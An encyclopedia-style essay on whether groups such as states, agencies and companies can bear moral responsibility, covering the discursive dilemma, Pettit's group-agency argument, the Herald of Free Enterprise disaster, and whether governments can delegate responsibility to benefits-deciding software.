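# Whether collectives can hold moral responsibility and delegate it to machines

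## Responsibility, collectives and delegation: the basic concepts

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of a group, such as a state or a company, for what the group does, as distinct from the responsibility of its members. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists. Some hold that only individual human beings can deserve blame, so that "the government wronged these families" is shorthand for a claim about ministers and officials. Others hold that some groups act and choose in ways that cannot be reduced to the acts of individuals. Governments have begun to run public services with software, which raises the further question of whether a group can delegate its responsibility to a machine or only the work.

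The word "responsibility" comes from politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, it became established in the modern European languages only toward the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government, meaning government that is responsible to the people. In the twentieth century, philosophers used it mainly to discuss free will and individual guilt.

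### A vote and its consequences

Suppose a national legislature votes to let software decide who loses a disability benefit. There is a respectable case for this, since human assessors are slow and often disagree. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) is wary of such systems but grants that they promise faster and more consistent decisions on disability benefits. A supplier builds the system, a minister approves it, an agency runs it and caseworkers send the letters. Two years later, it emerges that the software has been counting one-off back payments as regular income, and that several thousand people have lost money they were legally entitled to.

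The case is invented, but something similar happened in the Netherlands. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts how automated tracking of welfare benefits led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the resignation of the whole government in 2021.

Who is responsible for the lost benefits? The individual candidates are the members who voted yes, the minister, the head of the agency, the supplier's engineers and the caseworkers. The collective candidates are the legislature, the agency, the supplier as a firm and the state. Some would add the voters who elected the majority, or the people as a whole, in whose name the state acts. It is also possible that the software is responsible, or that nobody is. Several of these answers can be right at once, because "responsible" has several meanings.

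### Kinds of responsibility

The software is causally responsible for the losses, since its misreading of back payments produced them. So are a line of code and, further back, the vote. Causal responsibility implies no moral judgment, and people use the same sense when they say that a faulty gasket was responsible for a breakdown. Even a normal adult can cause something without being to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect, so blame may well be out of place.

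To be morally responsible for an act or omission is to be a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Since P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), many philosophers have tied blame to emotions such as resentment, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If the head of the agency saw the error rate in a trial run and launched the system anyway because the savings looked good, the claimants have grounds to resent her, not just to regret what happened.

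A minister who took office a month after the launch had no part in it, but claimants can still ask her why the system is running and expect a reply when they tell her that her reasons are poor. She is answerable, which means she can properly be asked to give reasons for a decision and to respond to criticism of it. In politics this duty comes with the office. The philosopher David Shoemaker uses the term differently, tying answerability to an agent's own evaluative judgments, which would make it odd to answer for a predecessor's choice.

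Liability means having to bear the cost of a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. In a standard example a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. He could have avoided the risk only by staying outside, yet most people think he owes the owner something. In the benefits case the treasury may owe every claimant the missing money with interest, even if each official behaved impeccably. (Some writers on collective responsibility use "liability" for blame as well, so their "group liability" can mean either.)

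Somebody ought now to trace the people who lost money and repair the system. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty like this, to bring something about or prevent it, and it need not fall on whoever caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) raises the option of giving it to those most capable of preventing the harm. Here that might be the supplier's engineers, even if they built exactly what the agency ordered. Such duties also affect who is blamed later. People hold a captain responsible for a wreck because he was in charge of the ship's safety before the voyage.

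A citizen who voted against the government and campaigned against the benefits law will still help pay the compensation through her taxes. She owes this as a matter of political responsibility, which is what people owe, without personal guilt, for the acts of a political community because they are members of it or hold office in it.

### When blame is fitting

Aristotle set two conditions for praise and blame that most later accounts keep in some form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the act must originate in the agent, free of external compulsion, and the agent must be aware of what she is doing. Many recent philosophers add that the agent must be able to recognise and respond to moral reasons.

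John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most influential modern account of how much control blame requires. On their view, a responsible person acts from a process that would register at least a coherent range of reasons, some of them moral. A person under hypnosis would behave the same way whatever reasons there were for behaving otherwise, so she does not guide her act in the way responsibility requires.

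Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person can be responsible even if she could not have done otherwise. They draw on a 1969 example from Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides by himself to do something, while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he shows signs of deciding differently. Black never has to step in. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. Philosophers still argue over whether the example works. A caseworker whose screen would have rejected any correction could not have stopped the letter. But if she was pleased to send it and would have sent it anyway, Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that the locked screen does not excuse her.

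Knowledge matters most when the harm lies some distance from the act. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio states the usual view as the principle that if an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the agent meets the relevant conditions on knowledge, then the agent is also responsible for Y. The legislators are responsible for their votes, and the votes helped to cause the wrongful cuts, so their responsibility for the cuts depends on what they knew or should have known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists rival standards. On the most demanding, an agent is blameworthy only if she is aware that her conduct is, all things considered, wrong. On the most lenient, the capacity for such awareness is enough. A legislator who never opened the trial report is not blameworthy by the demanding standard but may well be by the lenient one.

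The most contested requirement is that an agent be able to respond to moral reasons. Susan Wolf defends it with the story of JoJo, whom an evil dictator brings up to be a sadist like himself. JoJo does exactly what he wants and approves of his wants, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that any of it is wrong. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, among others, reject the requirement. They think that conduct reflecting the agent's own judgments about what matters is enough for responsibility.

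People can escape blame through an excuse or an exemption, which are easy to confuse. A legislator who relied on a falsified test report has an excuse because she can deserve blame in general but doesn't in this case. A small child has an exemption because nobody can reasonably demand better of him. If the software escapes blame, it is presumably exempt, like the child.

### Aggregates, organised groups and peoples

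Philosophers worked out these conditions with individual people in mind. Whether a group could meet them depends partly on what sort of group it is. Peter French, a leading defender of corporate responsibility, distinguishes aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate, such as the strangers on a beach, is merely a collection of people. If "they" leave litter on the sand, that means only that each of them left some. A conglomerate, such as a company or a cabinet, has roles and rules for reaching decisions, and it stays the same body as its members come and go.

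Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, places the dividing line at a group-level decision procedure whose results the members commit themselves, at least tacitly, to follow. The results depend on the members' input, such as votes or debate, but the procedure works differently from any one member's private thinking. When members carry out the results, their acts belong to the group as well as to them. For example, a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution may teach it because it is in the state's curriculum, and we cannot explain why he teaches it without mentioning the state. The same is true of a caseworker who thinks a new benefits rule is cruel but still sends the letter applying it.

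This sets the bar low. Five friends on a beach who talk until they all agree where to have lunch probably count as a group agent for Collins, and she notes that other theorists are stricter. (How a procedure can produce a judgment that none of the members holds is a puzzle in its own right.)

A people is harder to classify. It consists of the members of a political community taken together over time, not just the current electorate, and is distinct from both the individuals and the state's offices, such as parliament. It keeps no record of its deliberations, but it does hold elections, and Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* treats democracy as a process of collective decision that brings collective agency and a matching accountability.

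On Collins's test, citizens of a democracy can be members of the state because they largely accept its decisions and influence them through votes and petitions. Committed anarchists and children are not members, and neither are most people living under a dictator. So it seems that a people can act as a group through a democratic state but is little more than an aggregate under a dictator. Larry May uses the term "putative group" for an aggregate with enough potential leadership and solidarity to organise itself. That may be the best description of a people that has lost its state or not yet founded one.

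These different kinds of groups bear responsibility differently. Shared responsibility belongs to the individuals who together caused a harm, and once each has answered for their part, none is left for the group. Collective responsibility belongs to the group itself.

Virginia Held tests the boundary with the case of three pedestrians who find a man trapped in a collapsed building, his leg bleeding badly. They cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held considers the three responsible as a group for failing to organise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* finds this puzzling, since three strangers are an aggregate and all the blame should fall on them individually. The objection seems right if the only question is who deserves blame, but Held's point still holds as a claim that each of them had a duty to start organising.

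Blame can divide without remainder even if there is no fixed amount of it. Michael Zimmerman imagines several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If the blame were a fixed sum, each could reduce his own share by recruiting more pushers, which is absurd. Zimmerman concludes that every participant is fully responsible. Joel Feinberg and May instead weigh each person's contribution, but they do not treat blame as a fixed sum either. A large majority for the benefits law therefore does not reduce the blame of anyone who voted for it.

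Feinberg also gives a well-known example of fault that belongs to a group but not to its members. A philosophy department promises to supervise a student's dissertation, but the two professors who had agreed to do it leave, and none of their colleagues will read the thesis. The department has broken its promise, though no remaining member ever made one. A legislature could be in the same position if all its members had been replaced between the vote and the scandal. French cautions that a group's blame does not automatically imply that its members are guilty or that they are innocent.

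### Delegating a task, a decision and the blame

Delegation means giving someone or something else a task or the power to decide on one's behalf. If the legislature had written the benefit formula itself and used software to do the sums, it would have delegated a task. If it asks the software to work out from past records who no longer qualifies, and the letters go out based on the result, it has delegated the power to decide. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) draws a similar distinction between government "through" algorithms, such as tax processing under predefined rules, and government "by" algorithms, such as policing software that determines patrol allocations autonomously.

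An agency can cross this line without anyone deciding to. Noema describes how, in offices with backlogs and tight budgets, the software's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The clerk still formally makes the decision, but eventually he seldom overrides the software, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because he has forgotten how.

A legislature that hands over work or a decision sheds responsibility only if it is no longer blameworthy, answerable or liable for what follows. Handing something over does not establish that, and the answer may differ for each kind of responsibility. For example, a rental contract can oblige a driver to pay for part of an accident that was not her fault, but no contract can make the accident her fault.

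### What "non-algorithmic governance" means

Non-algorithmic governance is government in which people who can be held to account make the final judgment, even if software informs them. The name is slightly misleading, because an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and governments used these long before they had computers. Majority rule turns ballots into a winner, for example, and a points table for disability benefit turns symptoms into a sum of money. The sociologist Max Weber described an ideal bureaucracy that ran on explicit written rules. Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* traces both bureaucracy and algorithms to the assumption that individual human judgment is too limited and unreliable to trust.

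So the contrast lies in who makes the final judgment and whether they can answer for it, not in whether a mechanical rule is used. The count at the end of a parliamentary debate is mechanical, but the members have formed a view on the matter, and a journalist can ask any of them to defend it. Collins makes a similar point when she denies that a group's deliberation about moral reasons is "algorithmic or automatic", although the group follows a procedure throughout. Points tables are a borderline case. The official who applies one may exercise no judgment, but somebody chose the points and can explain them, so a human still made the last real judgment.

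Writers who favour human judgment at the end of the process differ on how much of it they require. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that algorithms should assist political decision-makers without replacing them, and that the final decision should rest with the people. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further, requiring an accountable human to be present in the act of deciding for a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions, including those that determine fundamental rights or have irreversible consequences. A legislature that reviewed its benefits software once a year and answered for it in public might meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second wherever a cut-off fell within that core.

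One reason for wanting a person there is that rules don't cover every case. The Regulatory Review concedes that which judge a defendant draws can make a difference of years in prison, and that algorithms might correct this, but it supports leaving prosecutors and defence lawyers room to respond to moral complexities that no rule foresaw. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a different reason. It argues that language models lack moral responsibility for their outputs and so can't be held meaningfully accountable, whereas judges and elected officials are moral agents for whom the principles they apply are supposed to mean something. The claim that no machine could ever be such an agent is stronger and needs a separate argument.

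An office can also be under algorithmic governance when a human signs its decisions. Many governments require an official to oversee the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes such rules, which appear to keep the accuracy and consistency of software while guarding against its risks. The clerk who no longer overrides anything would comply with such a rule, but his office still meets the definition above because he makes no judgment.

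In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation in which computers had replaced all the members, including the managers, and made the plans and decisions. He thought its operations would hardly change. A benefits agency run this way would still assess claims and send letters. Collins would not count it as a collective agent, because on her account a collective agent consists of at least two human beings. A claimant who wrote to ask why her payments had stopped would find that no person there had made the decision.

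## How a group reaches a judgment that its members do not share

A company or a public agency differs from an aggregate because it has roles and rules, which French calls its corporate internal decision structure. He thinks a company can have intentions because of this structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which fixes who holds which post and who reports to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedures, such as a quorum or a required signature, and others are the company's basic policies.

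Suppose a deputy director of the benefits agency signs an order to recover money from claimants. On French's account, the agency has ordered the recovery if her post gives her the power to issue such orders and the order follows the agency's procedure and fits its recovery policy. The agency's own reason is the policy, even if the deputy director signed because she wanted a promotion. If she had signed the agency's cars over to her brother, the structure would not have made that an act of the agency.

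Critics object that the official chart is often a poor guide to how a company decides. The decision may be made in a corridor conversation and the form filled in afterwards. Even where the chart is accurate, French explains only which acts count as the company's. The company's view might still be just the view of most people on its board. Showing that a group can hold a judgment of its own requires a case where the group's view differs from the view of most of its members.

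### A benefits board with three members

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found such cases in courts with several judges, in work that began in 1986. The same puzzle can arise on a three-member board that rules on penalties for benefit claimants. The law requires the board to impose a penalty if the claimant received too much money (A) and knew it (B), and forbids one otherwise. B here means that the claimant understood her payments well enough to know of any excess, so a member can accept B and deny A.

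| | Overpaid (A)? | Knew it (B)? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Member 2 thinks the agency overpaid the claimant, but that its letters were too confusing for her to have known. Member 3 thinks the claimant followed every payment closely and that the sums were right. All three members have reasoned correctly from their own view of the facts.

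In conclusion-based voting, each member decides privately whether a penalty is due, and the board counts those answers. The claimant avoids the penalty by two votes to one. In premise-based voting, the board votes separately on A and B, and the law determines from those results whether a penalty is due. Both pass by two votes to one, so the claimant pays a penalty that only Member 1 thinks she owes.

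The trouble arises because different pairs of members make up the majorities for A and for B, and only Member 1 belongs to both. With more conditions, the gap between the group's judgment and its members' judgments can widen. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a company whose three worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition passes by two votes to one. Premise-based voting then commits the company to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

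The same thing can happen when a single ground is enough. If a court must order a retrial if either of two grounds holds, one judge may accept only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three judges then want a retrial, though a majority rejects each ground.

Neither procedure is obviously right. If the benefits board votes on the conclusion and the claimant's accuser asks why she went free, the board has on record that she received too much and knew it. Premise-based voting gives the board reasons that support its ruling, but then two of its members must put their names to a penalty they consider unjustified. An appeal to public deliberation does not help much, because, as Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out, the ideal is ambiguous between the two: people can debate the premises and then vote either on those or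 on the conclusion. (Which procedure is right more often is a separate matter, on which the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about the reliability of majorities, has some bearing.)

A group can also keep its majority view on the conclusion and give up a premise. The board would hold that the claimant received too much and that no penalty is due, and infer that she did not know. A court could hardly reason backwards this way about a defendant, but a political party reviewing its programme might. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question or keep its answers consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

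### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that some cleverer voting rule would avoid the dilemma. List and Pettit prove that no rule can do so if it meets a few conditions, most of which sound harmless. They consider a group of at least two people who must say yes or no to several connected propositions, including A, B, "both A and B" and "not both". They assume that each member's own answers are rational, and they ask four things of the rule that turns these into the group's answers:

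- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of views that rational members could hold.
- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which views. If two members swapped all their opinions, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and must depend on this in the same way for every proposition.
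- Rational collective judgments: the group must take a side on every proposition, must never accept a proposition along with its negation, and must accept whatever follows from the things it accepts.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all four. The benefits board shows how List's short proof works. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two members accept A, two accept B and two (Members 2 and 3) accept "not both", so the board has to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to accept "both A and B", because it must take a side between that and "not both". But A follows from "both A and B", and the board has not accepted A.

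This reasoning does not depend on majority rule, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support, and even to one under which the smaller side wins. It extends to any larger odd-numbered group by adding members in pairs, with one of each pair accepting both A and B and the other denying both, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, a tie between "both" and "not both" is enough to cause the contradiction.

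Real groups do reach decisions, so they must be giving up one of the conditions. Systematicity is the most natural one to drop. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding, and premise-based voting abandons it by treating some propositions as prior and deriving the rest. A committee does this when it votes on whether a candidate is qualified and experienced and then treats the promotion as settled. The method works only if the members agree on what the premises are, and often they won't. A member who is sure that a penalty would be unjust may take that as her starting point and conclude that the claimant can't have known. (Later theorists have derived similar impossibilities without systematicity, using other assumptions in its place.)

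Companies tend to relax anonymity. List and Pettit suggest that shareholders implicitly give the directors authority to keep the company's positions coherent, regardless of the shareholders' combined views. This authority is seldom absolute, since shareholders can revolt.

Groups that rely on discussion are relaxing universal domain, because they hope that some combinations of views will not come up. This can work even if members disagree, as long as they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent because one rational person holds them. The benefits board cannot form such a line. Member 3 is alone on A, Member 2 is alone on B and Member 1 is alone on the penalty, so all three would have to stand at an end,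 where there is room for only two.

The last workable option is to leave some questions open. A group that endorses only what all its members accept will never contradict itself. List showed that a lower threshold can suffice. If a group has *k* propositions to decide, counting a proposition and its negation as one, then requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members prevents contradiction. The benefits board has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a board of three means everybody. The board would reach no finding on any of the propositions, and the claim would remain undecided.

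### Why consistency over time might amount to a mind

Many groups never vote on reasons, and their members back the same decision for different ones. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that such groups still face the dilemma, because their past decisions become premises for later ones. In his example, a political party votes by majority in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending.

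One party member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for the rest, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each position is coherent, but if the party follows the majority on each issue, it ends up promising more of everything with no new taxes. Pettit thinks this would make it a laughing stock. A group that exists to pursue some purpose has to look serious about promoting it, to its members as well as to outsiders, so it will be under heavy pressure to let its earlier commitments limit its later ones, a practice Pettit calls collectivising reason. It may revoke a commitment now and then, but nobody would take it seriously if it did so whenever one became inconvenient.

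Pettit next relies on a functional view of the mind, on which having beliefs and aims depends on how a thing behaves, not on what it is made of. A creature with beliefs tends to give one up when it meets contrary evidence. It accepts what follows from its beliefs or else drops one of them, and it acts in ways that make sense given its beliefs and aims. A group that collectivises reason does the same within its field of business. Pettit answers the objection that a committee isn't made of the right stuff by pointing out that there is nothing inherently mental about brain tissue either.

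This mind is the group's own. Because of the dilemma, any group that is determined to stay consistent will sooner or later have to adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. So "the board thinks" can't just be a short way of saying that most members of the benefits board think so. In the workers' company, the chair can announce that the company intends to forgo the pay rise before any of the workers intends it. They form their intentions to go along afterwards, because of the announcement.

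Pettit thinks a group's judgments are entirely determined by its members' judgments and their readiness to accept the procedure. Such a group, he thinks, is not much like a human being, because it has no senses or feelings, judges only matters connected with its purpose, and reasons laboriously. He still calls it a person, though of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", because it states its positions in words and others can hold it to them. This does not settle whether others can also blame it, since blame may require more than consistency.

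### The individualist reply

Individualists think group judgments can be described without group minds. Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s that to attribute a belief to a group is to attribute it indirectly to all or most of its members. The workers' company is a counterexample, because it chooses a sacrifice that none of its members favours.

Kirk Ludwig holds that each member of a voting body has a conditional intention to support whichever course of action wins the vote. On his account, once the votes are in, all the members intend the result, including those who voted against it. Because they accepted the procedure and carry out its result, no extra agent is needed to intend it. Ludwig adds that we expect much less of organisations than of people, and that a committee's mind can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

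*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* puts the dispute to an empirical test, using the United States Supreme Court. The justices publish their reasons, and legal scholars have found scores of discursive dilemmas among decisions in which no single opinion had majority support. In each case, people took the Court's decision to be the one most justices favored on who should win. A precedent guides later courts only if they can tell what reasons lay behind it. If the Court had formed a coherent view of its own in these cases, later courts should have been able to apply it. According to the legal scholars, later courts mostly found the decisions confusing. The paper concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about the design of institutions and gives no reason to believe in group minds.

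This is decent evidence against Pettit's prediction, since the Supreme Court has strong reasons to look coherent and yet does not reconcile its majorities when they conflict. It is weaker evidence against group minds in general. Pettit claims a mind only for groups that collectivise reason, and a court that counts votes on the outcome does not do so in cases where the reasons conflict. A benefits board that votes on A and B and applies the law to the results does collectivise reason.

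Ludwig's account also fits some parts of that board's work better than others. After the vote, Members 2 and 3 may well intend for the penalty notice to go out. But neither of them believes that the claimant owes the penalty, and the board has officially found that she does. An individualist can say that this finding is only an entry in the minutes that the members have agreed to treat as settled. That seems right, and Pettit could accept it, since he agrees that facts about the members determine everything about the group. But the minutes are a better guide to the board's ruling in the next similar case than a survey of the members' opinions on penalties, which could easily mislead. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether something we can describe, with some effort, in terms of individuals should also count as an agent in its own right.

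The claim that the members chose the procedure also needs qualification, because most people join organisations whose rules are already in place. Pettit counts them as endorsing the rules if they could object or leave but do neither. This is plausible for a board member with another career, but much less so for a caseworker who cannot afford to resign.

### Electorates, legislatures, cabinets and states

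An electorate does badly on Pettit's test. Polls may show that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Pettit says we can't criticise the public for this as we would a party, because each person's views may be consistent and nobody expects the public as a whole to reconcile them. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes a later book in which List and Pettit deny that any electorate holds attitudes as an individual does. Referendums would not change much, because voters could approve a tax cut one year and a costly new benefit the next, and no one would call the electorate back to choose between them. If a people can form judgments that meet Pettit's test, it has to do so through its institutions.

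A legislature is a mixed case. It votes on one bill at a time, often with a different majority for each, and this pattern leads to inconsistent decisions. It could cap the benefits budget in spring, widen eligibility in autumn and refuse in winter to reduce anyone's payments. Some legislatures guard against this with budget rules that require a source of money for every new expense. In others, a disciplined majority party controls the votes, so the legislature is about as consistent as the party. Courts also help afterward by interpreting conflicting statutes so that both can stand. A legislature with none of these safeguards would be hard to distinguish from a series of separate votes.

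The cabinet is the strongest candidate of the four. It is small, meets regularly and keeps minutes that officials treat as binding. In many parliamentary systems, a minister must defend the cabinet's decisions in public, even those she argued against, or resign. A prime minister who can settle conflicts between earlier and later decisions has the role List and Pettit assign to company directors. A fragile coalition's cabinet may fall short if it merely records what each partner demanded.

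Pettit lists states among groups with a purpose, and a state does keep some commitments, such as treaties and debts, after the cabinets that made them are gone. But it consists of many bodies that take little notice of one another. The tax office may treat a claimant's back payment as a lump sum while the benefits agency treats it as regular income. The state then has no single judgment about her money. It acquires one if she can appeal to a court and both offices follow the ruling, though this may take years. Where offices routinely ignore such rulings, Pettit's argument supports treating each office as an agent, but not the state.

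## Whether a group can deserve blame or praise

A cat pursues aims and learns from experience, so it is an agent of a simple kind, but nobody thinks it does wrong when it kills a bird. An agency that keeps its judgments consistent might be an agent in the same way and just as unfit for blame. Pettit takes up this worry in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007). He argues that an agent, whether a person or a group, is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

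- Value relevance: the agent faces a choice of its own between options that differ morally.
- Value judgment: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge how the options compare.
- Value sensitivity: it has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Pettit's conditions for moral responsibility are close to the usual requirements of knowledge and control. He is lenient about knowledge, requiring only the capacity to judge.

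### Pettit's conditions and the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency must decide whether to recover old overpayments, knowing that its records contain many errors. The choice matters morally because claimants may lose money they need. It is the agency's own choice only if the agency is an agent, which Pettit thinks he has shown with the discursive dilemma. In a later essay, *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he counts companies, churches, universities, political parties and states as agents, but not informal groups.

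The agency can also judge its options. Members can put any question to a decision procedure, so the agency's board can vote on whether it is fair to pursue people confused by the agency's own letters, just as it can vote on the budget. The board has this ability even if it never raises such questions. The agency would fail this condition only if its rules kept moral questions off the agenda and nobody inside could change those rules. Blame would then more plausibly fall on whoever set the agency up that way.

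Control is harder to establish because an agency acts only through people. If the caseworker controls whether she sends a letter, the agency seems to have no control left. Pettit answers by comparing the agency to boiling water that cracks a closed flask. One molecule breaks the glass by hitting a weak point, but the boiling also explains the crack because it made it practically certain that some molecule would do so. Similarly, the agency ensures that somebody will send the letters. If one caseworker refuses, her supervisor gives the file to another. The caseworker is responsible for carrying out the decision, and the agency is responsible for ensuring that someone would.

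The flask shows that explanations at two levels can both hold, but boiling water doesn't control anything. A better test, which Fischer and Ravizza apply to individuals, is whether the agency would behave differently if it had good reason to. If a memo showing that the recoveries were unjust would stop the letters, whoever held each post, the agency has the control that responsibility requires. Some agencies would fail this test, perhaps because nobody reads the complaints they receive. Such an agency might still be to blame for getting into that state, as a driver can be to blame for getting drunk.

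Pettit also thinks it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it is fit to be held responsible. Parents treat a child as accountable for small things partly so that the child will become responsible, and blaming a loosely organised church or nation may push its members to set up a body that can answer for the group. That is a good reason to express blame, but it doesn't make the blame deserved.

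### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The official record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation had confirmed that year.

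The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who had to make sure they were closed, thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and left for the bridge. The bosun noticed the doors were open but did not think it was his job to shut them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under company orders he assumed the ship was ready for sea unless told otherwise. On shore, managers had turned down requests from the company's captains for a warning light on the bridge, even though another of its ships had sailed with open doors in 1983. Sheen criticised several people by name and then the company as a whole: "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness."

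Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and most of the individuals. Under English law at the time, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not show that anyone was. The courts also would not add up several people's lesser failings to make one large failing of the company.

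Pettit uses this disaster to argue that blaming only individuals can leave a deficit of responsibility. The deaths warranted serious blame, but each person involved had a partial excuse, such as relying on a colleague, following the company's routine or not knowing about the earlier incident. Their combined blame may therefore fall well short of what the harm warranted. If the company meets the three conditions, it can bear the rest. Pettit adds that if only individuals could be blamed, people would have an incentive to organise so that they could profit from a harm while each kept a good excuse.

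The ferry company seems to meet the conditions. It could choose whether to fit the lights, its captains had told it why they mattered, and it fitted them to the *Herald*'s sister ships within days of the disaster. But individuals were also at fault. Sheen's court suspended the captain and the first officer, and the managers who dismissed the captains' requests also look blameworthy. The case is therefore better evidence that members' blame can fall short than that it can vanish.

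The reasoning also has a gap if taken as a freestanding argument. Survivors of an avalanche may feel that someone ought to answer for it when nobody should. A strong sense that blame is missing gives us a reason to look for a culprit, but the company is to blame only if it independently meets the conditions for blame. The deficit shows why it matters whether groups can be responsible, but the case that they can be must rest on Pettit's three conditions.

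### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. This kind of difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in a 1980 article on public officials.

The problem takes two forms. Sometimes someone is to blame, but outsiders can't identify them because meetings went unrecorded or accounts conflict. An inquiry with access to the files can often solve that. In other cases, the inquiry establishes what everyone did, but no one did anything bad enough to match the outcome, so more evidence doesn't help. The ferry case has elements of both. Sheen's investigation uncovered the managers' memos, and the gap between individual fault and the outcome became clear only afterwards.

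Thompson worried that blaming the organisation lets each official avoid personal blame. He argued instead for tracing personal responsibility further than people usually do, for example to the official who could have foreseen that an arrangement would fail and left it in place. In the ferry case, this points to whoever wrote or approved the rule that silence means the ship is ready. Pettit can agree with all of this, because on his view the company's blame adds to individuals' blame without reducing it. In practice, though, a company may well offer to take the blame so that the search for individuals will stop.

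British law later moved in Pettit's direction. Under a 2007 act, an organisation is guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a particular director is guilty. But lawmakers may have had practical reasons for this change, which would leave open whether a group can deserve blame.

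### Copp's argument from normative autonomy

In the ferry case most members did something wrong. The philosopher David Copp looks for cases in which every member does right and the group still fails. If a group can have a duty that none of its members has, or deserve blame that none of them deserves, its moral standing is partly independent of theirs. Copp calls this independence normative autonomy and concludes that some groups must be agents, since only an agent can have duties or deserve blame.

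In some of Copp's examples, which rely on the discursive dilemma, each member of a committee votes blamelessly but the committee reaches a decision it ought not to have reached. Another involves a prime minister whose personal obligations conflict with what the government ought to do. Dietz gives a simpler case of the same kind. I am on a mission with others to rescue some strangers when I learn that my child's life is also in danger. If I carry on, I will not have time to save my child. It seems that I ought to save my child and that we as a group ought to rescue the strangers. If I leave and the strangers die, the group has failed in its duty even though I did what I should.

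Ludwig rejects the argument. He thinks that claims about what a group does or ought to do are claims about what its members do or ought to do together. On this approach, "we ought to rescue the strangers" means that each of us has a strong reason to play a part in the rescue. The danger to my child outweighs my reason. If the strangers then die, something terrible has happened but no one has done wrong, and positing a group that did wrong explains nothing further.

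This seems right for the rescue party. It is a handful of people with no procedure for replacing a member who drops out, so it is hard to see what the group could have done apart from what each member could have done. The prime minister's case is different because governments can plan for such conflicts. A rule could hand the decision to a deputy whenever a minister's own family is at stake. If the government has no such rule and makes a disastrous choice, an individualist has to find the person who should have written one, who may have died a century ago. Similarly, Feinberg's philosophy department broke its promise after the professors who made it had left.

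One can accept such examples without accepting Pettit's view that groups have minds. *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (2011) defends Copp's position as a modest form of autonomy, compatible with explaining groups entirely through individuals. It rejects the stronger form it attributes to Pettit.

### Whether all the blame belongs to members

Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can have moral agency. Marion Smiley's *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* quotes him as writing, "Nothing else can literally be the bearer of full responsibility." For Narveson, blaming the ferry company must therefore mean blaming people who worked for it.

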